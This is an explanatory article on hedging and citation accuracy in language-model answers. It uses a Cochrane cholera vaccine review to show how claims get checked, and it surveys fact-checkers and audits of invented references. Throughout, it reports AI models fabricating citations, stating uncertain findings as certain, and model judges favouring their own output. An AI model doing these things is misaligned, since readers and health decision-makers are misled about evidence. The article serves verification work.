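The team trained on one dataset and tested several models on 10 tasks. Its method matched the confidence a model expressed to its internal confidence better than earlier methods did, without lowering accuracy. Rewarding self-judgment improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. People preferred the method's hedged texts to those of the strongest rival method 96% of the time on average, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

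The training target is still agreement among the model's own samples, so a model that repeats the same mistake in every sample will learn to state it confidently. For uncertain research, the second stage would also need the certainty rating as an input. Otherwise, it could remove "may" from a claim because the model has high confidence that the source contains the claim.

### The cost of hedging everything

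If every sentence includes "may", few can be wrong, but the hedges no longer show readers which claims have stronger evidence. In the cholera review, the evidence that two doses of Shanchol reduce cholera over one year is of high certainty. Readers familiar with GRADE would take "may reduce" to mean that it is of low certainty. If an answer also used "may" for the two-year result and for Euvichol, readers could not tell that the state of the evidence differs among the three. Somebody planning a vaccination campaign could reasonably conclude that nothing about these vaccines is established.

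*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, September 2026) scores answers to clinical cases from 1 to 5 on how they express uncertainty. It distinguishes a general disclaimer from a statement of exactly what is uncertain. False certainty earns a 1, and a generic hedge such as "please consult a doctor" earns a 2. Naming the source of the uncertainty, as in "without a chest X-ray, it is not possible to exclude", earns a 3. The table applies the scale to a question about how well Euvichol-Plus works.

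| Score | What the answer does | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States something uncertain as certain | "Euvichol-Plus is 69% effective." |
| 2 | Hedges in general terms | "Effectiveness varies, so please consult a doctor." |
| 3 | Names the source of the uncertainty | "Without a randomized trial, it is not possible to give a firm figure." |
| 4 | Separates what is known from what is missing | "Shanchol, which has the same formula, reduces cholera. Reviewers found no randomized trials of Euvichol-Plus itself." |
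| 5 | Also grades the conclusions and explains how to reduce the uncertainty | "Reviewers think it reasonable to expect protection similar to Shanchol's, but the size is unknown. A randomized trial would measure it." |

The second answer would fit any question about any vaccine. The third gives the reader something to look for, and someone who knows of a new trial can correct it.

Jiang and colleagues based this part of the rubric partly on HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers to health questions against criteria written for each case. One of its themes is "Responding under uncertainty". Such criteria can require an answer to name the missing fact, so a stock disclaimer would not meet them. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether different raters using their rubric would give the same scores.

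### How readers respond to length and wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three.

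With the models' ordinary explanations, participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, they would rate the correct one higher about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The models' internal probabilities would be higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained usable information about reliability that the explanations didn't convey. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

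In a second experiment, the team varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began with "I am sure", some with "I am somewhat sure" and some with "I am not sure", and participants' trust closely followed the stated confidence. Participants trusted long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, more than short ones of 24 to 34 words, and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer and its confidence. The extra text did not help them identify wrong answers. They ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

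The team then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. With these responses, participants' trust was closer to the models' real accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer. This comparison reused existing responses, so it does not show how people would react to a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

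These questions had one right answer, and "I am not sure" referred to the model's knowledge, not a gap in the research. The effect of length is still a reason for caution when writing about uncertain evidence, because an invented mechanism makes an explanation longer and may gain the reader's trust for that reason alone. It seems sensible to add only what the reader needs to judge a finding.

### A pattern for the answer

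A writer can do this by stating each result's finding, its size, its conditions, how certain it is, and what remains unknown. For the two-year Shanchol result, these are as follows.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | Two doses of Shanchol probably reduce cholera. |
| Size | They prevented an estimated 64% of cases (95% interval 19% to 84%). |
| Conditions | The comparison was with a placebo, over two years. |
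| Certainty | It is moderate, because two trials found effects of different sizes and nobody could explain why. |
| Unknown | No randomized trial had measured how well Euvichol-Plus works. |

The finding comes first because it is the part most likely to be right, and a reader who stops there will still have a supported claim. Its verb should match the certainty rating, in case someone quotes the sentence alone. When the reader's own risk is known, the description of the effect's size should include the number of cases prevented.

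A full answer to "How well do oral cholera vaccines work?" could then read:

> Constructed example: Two doses of an oral cholera vaccine reduce cholera, but the size of the effect depends on the vaccine and the length of follow-up. In randomized trials, two doses of Shanchol prevented an estimated 37% of cases over one year (95% interval 15% to 53%, high certainty). Over two years they probably prevented about 64% (19% to 84%, moderate certainty, because the size of the effect varied between trials). Dukoral prevented an estimated 76% over at most two years (35% to 92%, high certainty), but no trial in the Cochrane review compared it with Shanchol. The review's search, which ran up to February 2023, found no randomized trials of Euvichol-Plus, now the main vaccine for mass campaigns. The reviewers think it is reasonable to expect protection similar to Shanchol's, because the two vaccines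 produce comparable antibody responses.

The first sentence has no hedge because the evidence doesn't warrant one. Each expression of doubt is about a particular result and includes the reason for it. The answer leaves out the five-year figure of 80%, which comes from a single trial and would need its own explanation, so a reader planning for the long term would need to ask for it.

A writer with room for only one sentence can give a range instead of the separate figures: "Two doses reduced cholera by an estimated 37% to 80% in trials, depending on the vaccine and the length of follow-up, but no randomized trial has tested the vaccine now most widely used." The sentence should include the date of the search if a newer trial might exist.

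A model without the review should give even less detail and make clear that the limit is in its own knowledge: "Trials show that two doses of Shanchol reduce cholera. I can't give a reliable figure without looking up the Cochrane review." Asking a model to preserve the source's certainty helped somewhat in the tests described earlier, but it has no effect here because the model has no source to follow.

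## Checking citations claim by claim

A carefully worded answer can still cite a paper that doesn't support it, and the only way to find out is to compare the answer with the paper. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and plans. A list of citations under an answer often settles only the first question, and sometimes it settles none of them.

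### The order of the steps

Anyone checking an answer can work in this order:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims, keeping each result together with its conditions and certainty.
2. Confirm that each cited work exists and is the one the citation names.
3. Find the passage that should support the claim.
4. Compare the substance, the conditions and the certainty, one at a time.

In the second step, the checker has to compare the title, authors and year in the citation with those on the linked page, because a working link can lead to a different article. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o wrote literature reviews on mental health with 176 citations, 35 of them to works that did not exist. It gave DOIs for 33 of those works, and 21 of the DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects.

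A database record doesn't prove that a cited work exists. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) explains that Google Scholar creates a bare record for any reference it can't match to a document. An invented reference can get a record this way and then be cited by people who trust the record. Readers can avoid this problem by opening the work itself.

A citation's link can lead to a different source from the one named and still support the claim. The reviewers in *Prompt matters*, a test of chatbots on a urological condition, had a separate category for such citations. Correcting the reference fixes them. If the cited source is real but doesn't contain the information, the writer needs to change the claim or find another source.

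It helps to search for the passage by the claim's conditions before its number. For a claim about a single dose, searching for "single dose" finds the results the claim has to match, whereas searching for "80%" finds the sentence the writer may have copied from.

### A worked check against the cholera review

> Constructed example: A single dose of Shanchol gives 80% protection at five years (Cochrane review of oral cholera vaccines).

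"A single dose of Shanchol gives 80% protection at five years" is one atomic claim, although it contains several details. A program might split it into "a single dose of Shanchol gives protection", "Shanchol gives 80% protection" and "Shanchol gives protection at five years". The cholera review has a result that seems to support each of these, so all three would pass, and the program would miss the error, which is in how the original claim combines them.

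The review exists, but an earlier Cochrane review also covers killed cholera vaccines, so the checker should confirm that the citation refers to the 2024 one. The checker should then find the row with the 80% figure and the closest row for a single dose.

| Part of the claim | What the claim states | Row with the 80% figure | Closest single-dose row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Shanchol | Shanchol | Shanchol |
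| Doses | One | Two | One |
| Outcome | "Protection" | Cholera | Cholera |
| Follow-up | 5 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| Effectiveness | 80% | 80% (74% to 85%) | 39% (30% to 47%) |
| Certainty | Stated as fact | High | High |

The claim matches the two-dose row in everything except the number of doses. Its firm wording would also be right for that row, because the evidence is of high certainty. Someone who checked only the vaccine, the percentage and the follow-up would miss the error. A health ministry deciding whether to stretch a limited supply by giving each person one dose might then rely on the claim and expect about twice the protection that the trial found at two years.

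The right verdict is "unsupported", not "contradicted", because the review has no single-dose estimate at five years. There are two ways to correct the claim:

> Constructed example: Two doses of Shanchol gave an estimated 80% protection against cholera at five years in one trial.

> Constructed example: A single dose of Shanchol prevented an estimated 39% of cholera cases over two years. The review has no estimate for a five-year period.

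Both versions are accurate, but only the second answers a question about a single dose. A program that repairs claims by making the smallest possible edit would probably produce the first. The Shanchol trials took place in India and Bangladesh, so someone advising travelers from a country without cholera would still have to consider whether the results apply to those travelers.

### Programs that check claims

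Automated checkers follow much the same steps. FActScore, from 2023, split model-written biographies into atomic facts and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. SAFE, from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with web searches. Later systems have kept the basic design, in which one component splits the answer into claims, another finds evidence and a third checks whether the evidence supports each claim.

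The verdict often comes from an entailment model, a program trained to estimate the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. A checker uses the source passage as the first text and the claim as the second, and accepts the claim if the probability of implication is above a threshold. When the claim about a single dose is checked against the two-dose row, the correct result is "neither". But the two texts share almost all their words, so a checker with a weak model may accept the claim.

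A good entailment model should reject a claim that says "reduces" when the source says "probably reduces", because the source doesn't imply the claim. But if high-certainty evidence supports "reduces" and the claim says "may reduce", the claim would pass, because "reduces" implies "may reduce" in ordinary logic. To catch both faults, a checker needs to compare the certainty of the claim and the source separately.

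The "neither" verdict is often the most important one. For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models from three families write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of atomic claims against Wikipedia and selected web pages. In a random sample, the sources supported 68.4% of the claims and were insufficient to judge 30.5%, leaving about 1% refuted. A checker that looks only for contradictions would therefore flag about one claim in a hundred, while one that requires support would flag nearly one in three. Saeed and Razniewski point out that the evidence can't show whether the undecided claims are obscure knowledge or plausible inventions.

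Other checkers use a general language model as the judge. It can read a longer passage and explain its verdict, but it has its own biases. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that judges sometimes favored longer answers or the answer they saw first, and that their agreement fell toward 70% when they compared models of similar quality. Those tests compared whole answers, so the order effect matters less when a judge sees one claim and one passage. The overview also warns that verdicts depend on the prompt, which applies to claim checking too.

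Having a model check its own work is also unwise. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 more recent models. Most of the effects had faded, but model judges' preference for their own output had grown stronger.

SourceCheckup (2025) checked claim by claim whether the sources that models cited in medical answers supported the statements in those answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that SourceCheckup found that valid links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when models used retrieval. A tool that checks only whether links work would therefore have missed the unsupported statements.

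### Whether checkers notice a dropped hedge

A checker's definition of an error determines what it can find. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (September 2026), which describes a method for checking medical answers one fact at a time, defines hallucinations as statements that are factually incorrect and contradict established knowledge. Changing "probably reduces" to "reduces" need not contradict established knowledge, so it may not count as an error under that definition.

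HalluHard's judge treats overstated certainty as an error, but its results don't show how often it catches a missing hedge. The closest evidence comes from Belem and colleagues' certainty judge, which compared pairs of sentences and caught most deliberate changes in certainty, with some false alarms. That task is easier than finding the right row in a long review and noticing the rating beside it.

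Anyone who relies on a checker can test this by making small changes to a supported claim. The examples below use the review's moderate-certainty result for Shanchol at two years.

| Change | Constructed claim | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Two doses of Shanchol probably prevent about 64% of cholera cases over two years." | Supported |
| New wording, same meaning | "Over two years, two doses of Shanchol probably avert about 64% of cholera cases." | Supported |
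| Hedge removed | "Two doses of Shanchol prevent about 64% of cholera cases over two years." | Too certain |
| Hedge weakened | "Two doses of Shanchol may prevent about 64% of cholera cases over two years." | Too tentative |
| Doses removed | "Shanchol probably prevents about 64% of cholera cases over two years." | Too broad |
| Follow-up changed | "Two doses of Shanchol probably prevent about 64% of cholera cases over five years." | Unsupported |
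| Vaccine changed | "Two doses of Euvichol probably prevent about 64% of cholera cases over two years." | Unsupported |

The tester should build many such sets from different reviews and report the result for each kind of change. An overall accuracy figure could look good because the checker catches every claim in which the vaccine was changed, even if it misses every claim in which "probably" was dropped. The reworded claims measure false alarms. Without them, a checker that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

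### Detecting and repairing broken links

Checking whether a link works is the easiest step to automate. In April 2026, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested links from ten systems on 100 research questions, and from three models on 2,177 questions from 32 fields. The researchers counted a link as broken if it returned an error or failed to connect, then looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. An archived copy showed that a broken link had once been real, and they classed broken links without one as invented. The archive is incomplete, so some of these may also have been real.

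On the 100 research questions, the share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for the deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. For four OpenAI models with search, every broken link was invented. On the larger set of questions, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in health and medicine were broken, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

The team then gave three models a tool called urlhealth, which tests a link and reports whether it is live, dead, probably invented or impossible to classify. The models answered 435 questions and could test and replace their links over several rounds.

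| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with the tool | Links the tool could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | About 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the final rates of broken links are probably too low. The tool couldn't classify many links because of paywalls, timeouts and blocks on automated visitors. When the team opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 11% were neither live nor merely blocked. If that share applies to GPT-5.1, about 2% of its links were bad but not counted in its reported rate of 0.6%. The team also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were probably invented, which is inconsistent with a total of 0.6% broken. The tool probably reduced broken links to a few percent or less.

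The benefit also depends on the model. In an early trial, the small model gpt-5-nano used the tool but kept proposing links that had already been flagged, and 7.5% of its final links did not work.

Checking that a link works does not test whether the page supports the claim. A model can replace a dead link with a live page on the same subject that doesn't contain the cited result. Whenever a program changes a link, the checker needs to find the relevant passage on the new page and compare it with the claim.

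### Invented references in published papers

Models' invented references have spread into the research literature, where other people and models may find them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. They searched for each title in two large databases and matched 95.1% of the references. After removing non-academic sources and correcting titles that the software had misread, they looked up the 1.54% that were still unmatched in Google Scholar.

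A reference that is still unmatched may be real, because no database is complete. The team therefore didn't try to identify individual inventions. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, before language models came into wide use, and they counted only the increase since then. In simplified form:

invented references ≈ (unmatched share now − unmatched share before) × number of references

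| Archive | Main subjects | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine (journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. PubMed Central accounts for most of that total. The team read a random tenth of PubMed Central's recent papers, and the monthly figure is about ten times what that sample would contain, so it appears to be scaled up from the sample.

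Zhao and colleagues call the estimate conservative, with good reason. They count only titles that don't exist, so they miss real titles listed with the wrong authors. They also accept a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so an invented reference passes once enough people have copied it. The estimate could be too high, mainly if authors have begun to cite more real works that the databases don't cover.

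Invented references are spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The team estimates that arXiv's moderators missed 78.8% of the invented references in submissions. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published version.

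A familiar author's name doesn't show that a reference is real. When author names in an invented reference matched real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references.

### The Lancet audit and its units

A second audit, published as a research letter in *The Lancet* on May 7, 2026, covers only biomedicine. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, the team scanned 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 18, 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that, of the 97.1 million references the system could verify, 4,046 were to works that did not exist. These fake references appeared in 2,810 papers, 2,564 of which had only one or two. At the other extreme, 60% of the 30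 verified references in a 2025 paper on urinary surgery were to works that did not exist.

The audit uses two units, which are easy to confuse:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (end of the year) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The widely reported 12-fold increase, also cited in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), is in the number of fabricated references. The share of affected papers rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* states that more than 4,000 papers contained such citations, but the analysis found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. A later sentence in the article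 correctly gives the figure as references. The Shanchol claim contains the same kind of error, a real number applied to the wrong thing.

The two audits also differ on how common the problem is. Zhao and colleagues' sample from PubMed Central averages about 51 references per paper, so a rate of 0.27% in August 2025 means roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, or 27 times the Lancet figure for the end of that year.

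Most of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. According to Practical Neurology, the Lancet audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, and an invented reference may well lack one. The Lancet team also estimated how many of the references it flagged were actually invented, but not how many invented references it missed. Its figure is therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate covers more kinds of reference but depends on the assumption that ordinary matching errors stayed constant.

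Neither audit proves that language models caused any particular case. The Lancet team lists paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes. But Zhao and colleagues find more invented references in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which supports the link with language models.

### Why false alarms matter

Inventions are rare in published papers, so even a very accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms. Let π be the share of references that are invented, s the share of inventions that the checker flags, and f the share of real references that it flags by mistake. Then

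share of flags that are correct = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

A checker that wrongly flags 0.1% of real references would raise about 97,000 false alarms over 97.1 million references. Even if it also caught all 4,046 invented references in the Lancet audit, only 4% of its flags would be correct.

The Lancet team avoided this by passing flagged references through several filters and then searching four databases. The system's precision was 91%. If that applies to the final count, about 360 of the 4,046 were false alarms, or roughly one per 270,000 references checked.

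The same checker would work well on chatbot answers in which one reference in ten is invented. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 99% of its flags would be correct. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use until the buyer knows how common invented references are in the texts to be checked.

Many real checkers have much higher false alarm rates, particularly when a language model judges whether a paper exists. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested this with papers from 2024 and 2025, most of them too recent for the models to have seen in training. The false alarm rates of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick rose by 35 to 62 percentage points on these papers. A Qwen model flagged 89% of the real papers. A check that looked only at DOIs did slightly better on newer entries, because recent papers include DOIs more consistently.

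A paper's absence from a model's training data is not a good reason to call it fake, so the checker should always look up whether the paper exists. Without a lookup, it is most likely to reject the newest evidence. In an answer about cholera vaccines, it might delete the recent observational studies of Euvichol and leave only the review that found no trials.

### Whether invented references are disappearing

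On November 28, 2026, the title of Retraction Watch's weekly list of links, *Weekend reads*, included the line "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". A likely basis is a case study that Queen and Zou published earlier that month. It repeated a 2023 experiment in which Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and tried to find every work cited. In the original experiment, 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were fake. Walters and Wilder's paper, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, also lists six earlier studies, in which 51% of 732 citations were invented.

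When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a citation. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate of invented citations for the leading models in their results as at or near zero. Some other models still invent citations. The study calls a finding "expired" when the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. A finding with an original rate of 55% would count as expired at 11%, so the label doesn't mean that the problem has gone.

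Results on other tasks are less encouraging. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts. Invented citations became much rarer between GPT-3.5 and early GPT-4o models, but GPT-5.1 did significantly worse, at 6.57%. Newer models also gave more citations per document, so there can be more citations to check even when a smaller share are invented. GPT-5.1 is older than the models that did well in the repeated experiment, so the two results don't conflict, but they do show that models can improve on one task without improving steadily on another.

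In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems write 36 academic documents. Stricter demands for citations were associated with more invalid references, while prompts without such demands more often produced unsupported claims. The evidence is weak, with only about nine documents per system, but it is a reason not to demand a fixed number of references when the literature may not contain that many.

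Published papers will take longer to improve than the models. The Lancet team estimates that publication takes 100 to 200 days from submission, so papers from early 2026 may contain the output of models from mid-2025. Existing fakes will remain in the literature unless somebody corrects them, and Tay warns that systems that search the open web can treat them as real.

The evidence for a decline concerns citations of works that don't exist, and doesn't show that models now describe real papers more accurately. In HalluHard, search fixed most of GPT-5.2 Thinking's wrong references, but misreported papers remained about as common. Queen and Zou classify hallucinations in niche subjects as weaker than before but still present. Repeating HalluHard's content check on newer models would show whether they also misreport papers less often. Until then, readers who no longer find fake references still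 have reason to carry out the later steps.

### How often people misreport papers

Researchers also cite papers for claims the papers do not support. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* quotes an error rate of 25% in medical journals, with about half of the errors being major. The minor errors include secondary citations, in which an author credits a finding to a paper that took it from another source.

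The rate varies greatly between papers. The same article examined how others had cited a 2020 paper on folic acid in food and the risk of neural tube defects, a group of birth defects. It found that 70% of the citations were inaccurate, compared with 12.3% for 19 other papers from the same laboratory. Half of the citing papers it evaluated contained at least one major error, most commonly an incorrect or reversed finding.

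Among claims with a correct reference, HalluHard found that 24% were unsupported for Claude Opus 4.5 with search and 49% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search. The human rate looks similar to Claude's. The comparison is rough, because HalluHard also counted partially supported claims as failures and the human figure includes secondary citations. Still, the human rate means that perfect accuracy is the wrong baseline for a model that replaces a human writer.

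If a review article misreports a trial and a model accurately repeats the review, the model's claim will match its cited source but still be wrong about the trial. To find the error, the checker has to follow the review's citation to the original study.

### When a person has to read the source

A program can test every link and flag many unsupported claims. A person should read the source, including the relevant tables and methods, in these cases:

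- Someone will act on the claim, for instance by choosing a dose or planning a vaccination campaign.
- The cited work reports the finding secondhand.
- The certainty rating or an important condition is in a different part of the document from the result.
- The program could not open the source, or read only its abstract.
- The claim is that no evidence exists, which depends on where and when somebody searched.
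- Two sources disagree.
- The program has flagged a reference as fake and somebody intends to delete it or accuse its author.

Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Citation integrity in the AI era* that medical citations that don't support their claims can distort risk estimates and clinical recommendations.

For the remaining claims, a person can read a random sample. If a share r of the claims is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in n randomly chosen claims is about (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest fault rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

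r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 20 checked claims have no faults, r is about 14%, so as many as one claim in seven could still be wrong. Lowering r to 5% takes about 60 claims without a fault, more than many answers contain. It therefore takes far fewer claims to show that a system is poor than to show that it is good. A sample also gives no assurance about any particular claim it leaves out, so the person should read the sources for the important claims first and sample only the rest.
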